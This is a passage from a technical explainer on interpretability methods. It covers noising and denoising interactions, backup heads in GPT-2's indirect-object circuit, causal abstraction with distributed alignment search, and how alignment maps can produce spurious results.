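Noising therefore tests whether a node is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. In the imaginary "Nobel Peace" circuit, a neuron relies on a head's copy of "Nobel". If the corrupted prompt replaces both words, noising either the head or the neuron breaks the answer. Denoising the neuron restores the answer, but denoising the head does not, because "Peace" is still missing. The neuron's clean value already includes the head's contribution, so denoising can reveal a single cross-section of a circuit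 and miss everything before it.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this disagreement to sort edges. The method searches for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and edges found by both belong to sums, which the paper calls ADDER gates. The two searches must be equally strict, because if one keeps more edges than the other, some edges of a sum are mislabeled.

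Their analysis also shows why ordinary circuit searches, which mostly use noising, leave out redundant parts. A gradient method gives both inputs of an OR gate a score near zero and drops both. A greedy search removes edges one at a time, so it drops the first input and then keeps the second, which has become necessary. The resulting circuit lacks one input but still reproduces the model's behaviour, so a faithfulness score cannot reveal the omission.

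AND and OR gates describe real nodes only approximately. Backup in language models is usually partial, and some heads work against the correct answer, a role neither gate describes. Whether nodes form an AND or an OR gate also depends on which prompt counts as clean. If the experimenter swaps the two prompts and measures the preference for the other answer, noising becomes denoising and every AND gate becomes an OR gate.

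### Why transformers produce interactions

A patched attention head adds a vector $h$ to the residual stream, which also carries a vector $r$, the sum of the layer's input and the outputs of the layer's other heads. Later layers receive only the total, $r + h$. Noising changes $h$ while $r$ stays clean, and denoising changes $h$ while $r$ stays corrupted. Attention, MLPs and normalisation are all nonlinear, so the effect of changing $h$ usually depends on $r$, and the two methods can disagree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the skip connection carries a signal around every head and every MLP, so this can happen whichever one is patched.

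They also prove a limit on its size. The interaction can be no larger than the product of three quantities:

- how far the change of prompt moves the node's output;
- how far it moves the rest of the stream;
- how sharply the downstream computation curves in the region between the four runs.

If any of these is zero, noising and denoising agree. The third depends partly on the choice of outcome. Suppose two nodes each add 2 to a logit difference that is otherwise zero. The four runs give logit differences of 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the interaction is zero. Converted to probabilities of the correct answer between two candidates, these become 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, and the softmax introduces an interaction of −0.28.

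Interaction is rare in the artificial networks that researchers often use to test circuit-discovery methods. The Tracr compiler turns programs into transformer weights and gives each program variable its own directions in the residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that 99 of 129 such networks had no interaction above 0.00001 for any node and pair of inputs, so a method can do well on these networks and still fail on a trained one.

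Every attention head in trained models was patched by both noising and denoising, and the two resulting rankings of heads were compared using rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means the rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relation.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 Small | 0.996 |
| Indirect objects, names swapped | GPT-2 Small | 0.919 |
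| Gender bias | GPT-2 Small | 0.603 |
| Later of two years | GPT-2 Small | 0.513 |
| Indirect objects, unrelated names | GPT-2 Small | 0.509 |
| Indirect objects, unrelated names | GPT-2 Medium | 0.15 |
| Later of two years | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the task with years, the model should complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the high correlations to prompts that barely differ, as the bound would suggest. Symmetry may also contribute. When the two prompts differ only in which name is correct, either can serve as the clean one, and noising in one direction is the same experiment as denoising in the other. Each head will therefore have the same average noising and denoising effect over a dataset that contains every pair in both orders, however large the interactions are on single prompts. Measuring the interactions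 on individual prompts would distinguish the two explanations.

### The indirect-object circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small is the best example of what interactions mean, because they described its parts before anyone measured the interactions between them. One can complete "John gave the bottle to" with "Mary" simply by collecting the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

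Seven groups of heads do this. The table lists one head from each group, written as layer and head, and its average effects on the logit difference over 1,000 prompt pairs from Vaidyanathan and colleagues. The corrupted prompts replace the names with three unrelated ones.

| Group (number of heads) | Role | Example | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token (2) | Record "John" at the word after it | L4H11 | 0.001 | +0.451 | 0.451 |
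| Induction (4) | Use that record to detect the repeated name | L5H5 | 0.020 | +1.062 | 1.082 |
| Duplicate-token (3) | Detect the repeated name directly | L3H0 | 0.000 | +0.544 | 0.544 |
| S-inhibition (4) | Steer name movers away from the repeated name | L8H6 | −0.021 | +1.236 | 1.214 |
| Name mover (3) | Copy the remaining name to the output | L9H9 | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| Backup name mover (8) | Help to replace missing name movers | L10H10 | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
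| Negative name mover (2) | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | L10H7 | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads. Its saved output favours "Mary", and nothing else in a corrupted run does, so patching it in raises the logit difference by 2.575. In a clean run, the rest of the model still favours "Mary", so noising L9H9 lowers the logit difference by only 0.294 and the head ranks 12th. L9H6, another name mover, ranks second for denoising but 142nd for noising, because noising it slightly increases the logit difference.

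The heads that detect the repetition show the opposite pattern. Noising L5H5 lowers the metric by 1.082, the second-largest effect in the model, but denoising it recovers almost nothing. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so even if the restored signal directs the name movers to the right position, they copy an unrelated name, which doesn't favor "Mary" over "John". All nine previous-token, induction and duplicate-token heads rank in the top 26 by noising effect, but only L5H5 does by denoising effect, in 19th place.

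Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, they knocked out all three and found that the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching with those heads knocked out and found other heads writing the answer. They labelled the eight strongest as backups, although only four behave like name movers. Of the other four, two copy both names and two favour the repeated one.

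Measuring faithfulness could not have revealed the omission. The full model has an average logit difference of 3.56. A circuit without any backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of that, while the 26-head circuit missed by 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But a greedy search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, so even this circuit is an incomplete reference.

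### Why single-node effects need not add up

When the experimenter noises two nodes together, the joint effect includes a term that neither node shows alone:

$$N(A, B) = N(A) + N(B) + X(A, B)$$

In the small model this is $4 = 1 + 0 + 3$. The cross-interaction $X(A, B)$ measures how much either node's effect grows when the other is removed. Its sign is easy to misread because redundancy makes it positive but makes the interaction of $A$ with the rest of the prompt negative (−3).

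A larger set of nodes has one interaction term for each subset of two or more nodes. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million such terms, so we shouldn't expect the 26 single-head effects to predict the effect of removing the whole circuit.

Noising more heads can do less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues lowered the logit difference by 4.75 when they noised the circuit's 26 heads, but by only 3.68 when they noised all 144. Noising the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact but raises it by about 1.1 if the circuit is already noised, so those heads push the output towards the correct name in ordinary runs and towards the wrong name when the circuit is missing. If the ordinary logit difference on these prompts is near the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, noising the circuit leaves "John" with a higher logit than the correct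 name, and noising every head leaves the two logits nearly equal.

Cross-interactions also distinguish relationships that single-head interactions do not. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive interactions with the rest of the model. But all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that detects the repetition have negative cross-interactions, as expected if the heads act in sequence and removing one makes the next less important. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have positive cross-interactions. Without the S-inhibition head L8H6, the two negative name movers do only half as much harm.

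The sign of a head's interaction is a poor guide to which other heads it can replace. The four backup heads that resemble name movers all have negative interactions, which suggests that they are redundant with the name movers. Yet removing the name movers hardly changes the effects of three of them. L10H2 has a much smaller interaction of −0.07, but removing the name movers raises its noising effect from 0.05 to 0.31.

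### Preemption

Philosophers illustrate this problem with a story in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies the story to neural networks. In overdetermination, both rocks hit at the same moment and either one alone would have broken the bottle, so removing just one throw makes no difference. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's rock would have broken it if she hadn't thrown.

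Backup heads are a case of preemption. Mueller argues that ablation can usually find the primary node but misses the backup until the primary is removed. Ablation finds the primary node only because backups in networks are imperfect. If the backup compensated fully, removing the primary node would not change the output. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several nodes cause the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so ablation can detect each one.

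Single-node effects can also miss a cause because dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder did not cause the survival. Similarly, a node can strongly affect a second node that matters for the answer and still have almost no effect on the answer.

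Mueller found such nodes in Pythia 70M, in a circuit that continues numbered lists. One learned feature in layer 3 promoted the next number, but nothing in the circuit fed into it. Mueller then used that feature's activation as the outcome, instead of the final logits, and found a sequence of earlier features that detect single numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing lists.

Mueller recommends looking for redundant causes by both ablating a node where it is active and activating it where it is not. This extends noising and denoising to tasks without matched prompts.

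### Removing the primary nodes first

If the experimenter already knows the primary nodes, they can search more directly. In a method they call conditional co-ablation, Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the primary nodes, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. In the small model, ablating $B$ on the clean prompt has an effect of 0 while $A$ is intact and 3 after $A$ is removed. The growth of 3 includes every interaction between the candidate and the removed set, so the experimenter doesn't have to list them separately.

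In GPT-2 Small, Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and tried to recover the eight documented backups from the remaining heads. They measured how often a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head. This rate was 94% for conditional co-ablation, 76% for the effect after removal alone, and 67% for the best gradient score from the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not only on how much the model is damaged.

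The test somewhat favours the method, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight backups by what they did after the same knockout. Evidence from other tasks is weaker. Gong and colleagues measured how much each head contributed to the repair in 12 further cases. The rank correlation between this contribution and their score was positive in 11 of them, but averaged only 0.12. The experimenter must also supply the primary nodes, which are often what they are trying to find.

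### Pinning witnesses and scoring sets

Another way to solve the puzzle about Suzy is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits. The bottle then survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw makes a difference again. In the theory of actual causality, a fact held fixed in this way is called a witness. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan and colleagues, October 2026) uses downstream nodes as witnesses and pins them to their values from the unpatched run. In the small model, pinning $B$ at its clean value of 0 raises the noising effect of $A$ from 1 to 4.

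Experimenters seldom know which nodes to pin, so they pin randomly chosen nodes, called witnesses, and average the results. They also patch sets of nodes, since patching a primary node and its backup together shows their joint effect without pinning. In the indirect-object task, the backup name movers scored 0.74 under noising without witnesses, and the primary ones scored 0.14. Using witnesses reversed the order, with 1.16 for the primary heads and 0.60 for the backups.

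Testing all sets is impossible, so their method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets are worth testing:

1. Give every head a trainable score for inclusion, and draw sets of heads according to these scores.
2. Patch each set, pin the chosen share of downstream heads (possibly none), and measure the effect.
3. Raise the scores of heads that make the sets' effects larger.
4. Reduce the size of the sets as training continues. In GPT-2 Small the sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.

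The final ranking comes from the gradients recorded during training. The researchers included JuntaLearner, their own method, in the comparison of head rankings described earlier, which covered five tasks in three models. The table shows its scores alongside those of two of the other methods.

| Ranking of heads | Removal | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
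| JuntaLearner, one setting for each model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The first row overstates the method's performance because it reports the best of many settings for each score. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner scores about the same as exact patching of single heads, which ignores joint effects. It is faster on Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model, where training took about 15 minutes on the slowest task and exact patching took 97 minutes. It is slower on the two smaller models. Training on single heads throughout, instead of starting with large sets, gave lower scores on every measure in all three models.

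Pinning helped much less. Holding all eligible downstream heads fixed lowered all three scores in GPT-2 Small and Llama. In Qwen3 it improved specificity but reduced removal and faithfulness. The default settings for all three models therefore pin no witnesses. Pinning every later head probably lowers scores because it also blocks the ordinary route by which early heads act. An S-inhibition head works by redirecting the name movers, so it appears to have no effect if their outputs can't change. Witnesses inspired the method, but its gains seem to come mostly from patching nodes in sets.

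### Remove interactions or report them

Researchers may want to remove interactions so that each node's score describes only that node, but the available methods have drawbacks. Ranking nodes by denoising leaves out the interaction but misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Using nearly identical prompts shrinks the interaction but hides parts of the mechanism. When the two prompts differ only by a swap of names, all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 under noising, including L5H5, which ranks second when the names are unrelated. Only a search over all combinations of nodes would be sure to account for every interaction, and that search is infeasible on a large model.

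Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that interactions should be treated as findings in their own right, as epidemiologists already do. They cite a study of patients in Finland in which drinking alcohol was associated with more infection by a stomach bacterium in younger people and less in older people. An average over all ages would have hidden both results. Similarly, a large interaction is a sign that a head's score depends on the prompts. Mueller adds that ignoring redundant nodes is worse than losing a few nodes at random, because some kinds of computation may be more redundant than others and would then be missing from every circuit.

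Reporting seems the better default, partly because it takes little extra compute. Two of the four runs are unpatched and can be reused for every node, so someone who has already noised all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small needs only 144 more patched runs and one unpatched run for each pair of prompts. The report should also include the spread across prompts, because the standard deviation of the denoising effect was larger than its average for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit. The experimenter still has to remove groups of nodes together to find out which other nodes are responsible for an interaction. Anyone who plans to disable a set of heads should measure the effect of removing the whole set, because single-head scores cannot replace that measurement.

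## Testing an algorithmic explanation by causal abstraction

A total effect measures how much the outcome depends on a node, but not what the node represents. Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about what nodes represent. The experimenter writes a simple algorithm that the network might be carrying out, matches the algorithm's variables to nodes, and uses the algorithm to predict the network's exact answer after each patch.

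### A worked example

Suppose that a network correctly adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two before it adds the third:

$$S = x_1 + x_2, \qquad \text{output} = S + x_3$$

The experimenter picks a node $N$ where the network might store $S$, such as the residual stream at one layer and position. The test needs two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the network on the base input but replaces the value of $N$ with the value it takes on the source input.

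With base (1, 2, 3), $S$ is 3 and the output is 6. With source (4, 5, 6), $S$ is 9 and the output is 15. If we run the algorithm on the base but set $S$ to its source value, we get $9 + 3 = 12$. If $N$ holds $S$, then copying $N$'s value from the source run into the base run should make the network output 12 too. Researchers call this pair of swaps an interchange intervention. The output 12 is informative because it is wrong for both inputs, and the network can reach it only by combining the first two numbers of the source with the third number of the base.

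One pair can mislead. If the source were (4, 5, 3), a node that holds the sum of all three numbers would also produce 12. Experimenters therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of pairs on which network and algorithm agree. For $n$ pairs of a base $b_i$ and a source $s_i$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\Big[\text{network}\big(b_i \mid do(N = N(s_i))\big) = \text{algorithm}\big(b_i \mid do(S = S(s_i))\big)\Big]$$

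The table shows the result for four possible contents of $N$. The last column assumes that all the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9.

| What $N$ holds | Answer after the patch | Total effect | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 9 | +3 | 10% |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 12 | +6 | 100% |
| $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ | 15 | +9 | 10% |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 0 | 6.7% |

The node with the largest total effect fails the test because it matches the algorithm only when the base and source have the same third number.

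Even a node with no effect agrees with the algorithm whenever both inputs have the same $S$, because the algorithm then predicts that the swap changes nothing. When the base and the source are the same input, the test just measures accuracy on the task, as Geiger and colleagues point out. An IIA is therefore hard to judge without knowing for how many of the pairs the algorithm predicts a changed answer. If the only answers are "yes" and "no", guessing scores about 50%.

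### The general definition

An alignment assigns a set of network nodes to each variable of the algorithm. The sets may not overlap, and some nodes can remain unassigned. For each variable, the alignment also includes a function that translates the nodes' values into a value of the variable. Let $\tau$ translate a state of the whole network $\mathcal{L}$ into a state of the algorithm $\mathcal{H}$, and let $\omega$ translate an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. Then $\mathcal{H}$ is an abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$ if every intervention $i$ that has a translation satisfies

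$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$$

On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the network and translates the resulting state. On the right, the experimenter translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm with it. Both procedures must produce the same state. IIA relaxes this requirement by comparing only the final answers and allowing some of them to differ.

The translation of a hidden node's value isn't known in advance, so Geiger and colleagues derive it from ordinary runs. The vector that $N$ holds on (4, 5, 6) counts as "$S = 9$" because $S$ is 9 when the algorithm runs on that input. Vectors that no input produces have no translation, so the test uses only values from real runs. The procedure fails if $N$ holds the same value on two inputs with different $S$. For example, a node that holds only $x_1$ has the same value on (4, 5, 6) and (4, 1, 6), although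 $S$ differs. Different prompts almost always produce different vectors in a transformer, so this problem rarely rules anything out there.

Geiger and colleagues check the full condition on a small, hand-built network. The network takes two pairs of shapes and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Each result is an intermediate variable that corresponds to four neurons. With three kinds of shape there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 of a base with two. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them, but checking every combination is impossible for a language model.

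The running example shows that a network can have more than one correct abstraction. Suppose the algorithm has one variable, $V = u$, and outputs $4V$, and $V$ corresponds to $A$. When the base is clean and the source is corrupted, the algorithm outputs 0, but the network outputs 3 because $B$ compensates. The algorithm and network agree on the other three combinations, so the IIA is 75%. We can repair the abstraction by aligning $V$ with $A$ and $B$ together, or by keeping $V$ aligned with $A$ alone and changing the algorithm's output to $\max(4V, 3u)$. Both versions have an IIA of 100%. The first leaves out the backup and the second includes it, so the choice between them depends on how much detail the explanation needs.

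### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a related method called causal scrubbing in 2022. An interchange intervention tests whether changing a variable produces a predicted new answer, whereas causal scrubbing tests whether the behaviour survives replacements that should make no difference. For base (1, 2, 3), the experimenter could take $N$'s value from (0, 3, 8), whose first two numbers also add up to 3, and take the values of supposedly irrelevant nodes from random inputs. The network should still answer 6. If $N$ actually held the sum of all three numbers, the answer would be 11. The usual score is the share of the network's performance that remains, averaged over a dataset. Causal scrubbing tests the claim that the other nodes are irrelevant, which an interchange intervention leaves untested because it keeps them at their ordinary values. However,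 scrubbing does not test which new answer a change in $S$ would produce. Asiaee notes that, depending on the score, one can read the result as the fidelity of a simplified explanation or as the effect of selected components.

### From cholesterol to neural networks

In *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, Zhang (2024) traces the theory, which predates its use in interpretability, to work by Rubenstein and colleagues in 2017 on when two causal models describe the same system. In their motivating example, some experiments suggested that raising total cholesterol increased the risk of heart disease, and others that it lowered the risk. Total cholesterol is a bad high-level variable because it is the sum of LDL and HDL, which affect the heart differently, so the effect of raising it depends on which of the two rises. Beckers and Halpern then gave formal definitions of abstraction between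 causal models, and later work allowed for approximate abstractions.

Geiger and co-authors applied causal abstraction to neural networks in 2020 and 2021. They swapped vectors between inputs to find out how a language model stores and uses relations between words, such as that every dog is an animal. These experiments aligned each variable in the algorithm with whole neurons, which are often not the right unit.

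In 2023, Geiger and colleagues published a general framework that removes this limitation by allowing interventions that change only part of a node's value. For example, setting the tens digit of a number to 4 turns 273 into 243. The network may have no separate node for the tens digit, but the intervention behaves as if it did. Setting the digit twice leaves only the last value, and setting two different digits gives the same result in either order. They prove that interventions with these properties work like ordinary interventions on a new set of variables, and use this to describe activation patching, path patching, causal scrubbing and several other methods in one mathematical language.

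### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and co-authors introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023 to find a variable that may be spread over many neurons. DAS rotates a node's vector into new coordinates, replaces some of the base's coordinates with the source's, and rotates the result back.

Suppose that two neurons store $S$ and $x_3$ in a mixed form:

$$n_1 = \frac{x_3 + S}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{x_3 - S}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \text{output} = \sqrt 2\, n_1$$

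Copying $n_1$ from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) changes the output to 15, and copying $n_2$ leaves it at 6. Neither neuron holds $S$, although the first has a large total effect. Rotating the neurons' values by 45 degrees recovers the original coordinates: $S = 3$ and $x_3 = 3$ in the base, and $S = 9$ and $x_3 = 6$ in the source. Replacing only the base's $S$ with the source's gives (9, 3). Rotating back gives $n_1 = 12/\sqrt 2$, and the network outputs 12.

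In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation, so the experimenter trains it. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the node's vectors on the base and the source, and let $R$ be a matrix with $k$ columns of length 1 at right angles to each other. The columns of $R$ span the subspace that should hold the variable. Training repeats these steps for many pairs, with the network's own weights frozen:

1. Run the network on both inputs and save $h_b$ and $h_s$.
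2. Swap the part of the vector that lies in the subspace: $h = h_b + R\,(R^\top h_s - R^\top h_b)$.
3. Continue the base run with $h$ in place of $h_b$.
4. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to raise the probability of the answer that the algorithm gives after the matching swap.

The experimenter then measures the IIA on new pairs. Since $R$ is trained to produce the algorithm's answers, a high IIA on the training pairs alone is weak evidence that the network computes those answers the way the algorithm does. The experimenter chooses the layer, the position and the number of dimensions $k$ before training $R$, although a later version of the method, Boundless DAS, also learns $k$.

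### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) uses DAS to study how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents months as points on a circle, so it might find the answer by moving six steps around that circle. Or it might add 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then convert 14 into February.

They trained separate subspaces for the starting month, the number of months to add and the resulting month, all at the last token. Just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping the starting month changed the answer as predicted in more than 95% of cases. Just after that MLP, this success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, while the rate for the resulting month reached 100%. Questions about weekdays, hours and plain addition showed the same pattern. This is strong evidence that the model combines its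 two inputs at layer 18.

However, even an IIA of 100% for the resulting month could not show which algorithm the model uses. A node that holds "14" and a node that holds "February" both make the model answer February when patched into another question about months. To tell the two algorithms apart, Feucht and colleagues patched the subspace into plain addition prompts, where the algorithms predict different answers. After a patch from the August question, the model answered 14. Across all questions about months, it gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered with a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but they produced different numbers after patching, which an algorithm that works only with positions on a circle could not explain.

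Patching also worked in the other direction. Patching the sum from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months made the model answer February, and such patches succeeded at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. The experiment also helped to locate errors. When the model answered a question incorrectly, such as twenty months after October, patching into an addition problem still produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

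Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. Groups of these neurons track the sum in cycles of different lengths, including 2, 5 and 10 rather than 7 or 12, which suits decimal numbers. To steer the model by changing these features directly, the researchers had to scale them up tenfold, so the features may be only part of what later layers use.

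### The objection from unrestricted alignment maps

DAS allows only rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map from nodes to variables to be so simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes almost meaningless if the map can be any invertible function of a layer's values. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

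- One could list all possible inputs one by one, as is true of texts.
- Different inputs produce different values in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some set of values that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

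These conditions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory when the vocabulary is large, but language models seem able to produce all their tokens in practice.

The proof works because a sufficiently complicated map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. In the addition example, the network does not have to compute $x_1 + x_2$ anywhere, since the map could compute $S$, put it in one coordinate, and use the other coordinates to identify the input. After the swap, the coordinates specify $S = 9$ and the base (1, 2, 3). The inverse map can then return whatever values make the remaining layers output 12, and the third condition guarantees that such values exist.

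Sutter and colleagues also tried to train such a map, since its existence does not guarantee that anyone can find it. They compared single neurons, linear maps and a nonlinear map (a reversible neural network) as the alignment map. They first tested a small three-layer network on a version of the task of comparing two pairs. With linear maps, the IIA of the expected algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the intermediate variables were stored earlier. With the nonlinear map, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The nonlinear map also gave an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights.

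The results were more extreme in language models. The algorithm for the indirect object task had one variable, which recorded whether the two names came in the same order both times or in reverse order the second time. Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

| Model | Can it do the task? | IIA with a nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, all sizes | No | 100% |
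| Trained, 31 and 70 million parameters | No | High, but lower than with random weights |
| Trained, 410 million parameters | Yes | Nearly 100% |

A nonlinear map can reach a perfect score even on an untrained network. The untrained models don't meet the theorem's last condition, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

One reply is to require the map to work on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear map worked on new prompts with familiar names but failed when the names in training and testing were different, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. Testing on new names, wordings or topics is therefore a much better check than testing on a random held-out part of the same dataset.

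Another reply is to restrict the map's complexity. For the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most complex map scored nearly 100% from the start. Intuitively this favours linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify the intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also learn part of the task. There is also good evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, which a linear map could miss. Sutter and colleagues recommend using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise comparing how accuracy grows with the map's complexity. Earlier researchers faced the same trade-off with probes, which are classifiers trained to read information from a network's values, and never agreed on how complex a probe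 should be.

### Spurious pathways in linear maps

Restricting the map to linear functions does not fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that controls the output, and make them look like one variable.

For example, suppose that one neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and that no later node uses it. A separate direction controls the verb, with negative values leading to "is" and positive values to "are". Both "the man" and "the woman" have −0.5 on that direction because both are singular. Now suppose that DAS picks the diagonal between the two directions. Patching "the woman" into "the man" along the diagonal changes each coordinate by +1:

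$$\begin{pmatrix}-1\\-0.5\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The verb becomes "are". An experimenter could conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, although gender never affects the verb in ordinary runs.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly, another controls the output, and the inputs within each group are similar enough. They prove a similar result for pure rotations under stricter conditions. A trained subspace can also rely on a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs. Parasite features do not require such a pathway, since both directions may be active in those runs.

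The effect occurs in real models. The researchers used a map only slightly more flexible than the rotation in DAS. It rotates the vector and then applies a linear transformation to two of the coordinates. In Pythia 1B, they found a subspace through which the subject's gender strongly affected whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone also had some effect, but less consistently.

Their other example is more worrying because the variable is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a benchmark had included the hypothesis that Llama 3.1 8B might do the same. If so, patching in the carry variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, while the model computes 27 + 64 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had not found such a variable, but patching a subspace found with the more flexible map changed the answers as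 predicted.

Two checks suggested that this subspace was spurious. The researchers moved the vector to many points in the two-dimensional subspace and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. In subject-verb agreement, the model does use whether the subject is singular or plural, and for that variable the prompts lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

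They also removed the subspace. Accuracy on addition was then 98.8%, compared with 99.1% in the intact model and an average of 99.12% when they removed random subspaces of the same size. The model therefore hardly needs the subspace to add, although the researchers acknowledge that self-repair could hide a larger role. The IIA shows that the subspace can control the answer, but this result is a good reason to also measure the total effect of removing a subspace, which tests whether the model normally relies on it.

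### Finding the inputs on which an abstraction holds

An IIA of 78% could mean that an explanation is slightly wrong everywhere or that it is right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, distinguish these cases in four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment, for instance with DAS.
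3. Connect two inputs if swapping in either direction gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group, and examine which properties it uses.

The first test used GPT-2 Small, trained to evaluate the logical formula $(o_1 \land o_2) \lor o_3$. The final answer seemed to be present at an early position, with an IIA of about 0.78. But the inputs on which the alignment worked were mostly ones where $o_1 \land o_2$ was false, so the answer was the same as $o_3$. This suggests that the node holds $o_3$ rather than the final answer.

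A short calculation supports this reading. Suppose that the node holds exactly $o_3$, and that each of the three variables is true half the time. If $o_3$ is true in the source, the patched network and the algorithm both answer "true". If it is false, they agree only when $o_1 \land o_2$ has the same value in both inputs, which happens with probability $0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 0.625$. The expected IIA is therefore

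$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.625 = 0.81$$

which is close to the measured value. Li and colleagues then repeated the procedure for $o_1 \land o_2$ and found that the model computes the formula in the form given above. It does not use the equivalent formula $(o_1 \lor o_3) \land (o_2 \lor o_3)$.

One experiment tested the hypothesis that Gemma-2-2B-Instruct answers questions about a list of ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", by using the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of input pairs were connected. The abstraction worked mainly for the first three statements and the last one, which matches what other researchers found by inspecting each position by hand. Inputs selected by a classifier that used only the position had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90%, compared with 98% for a classifier that used learned features from inside the model.

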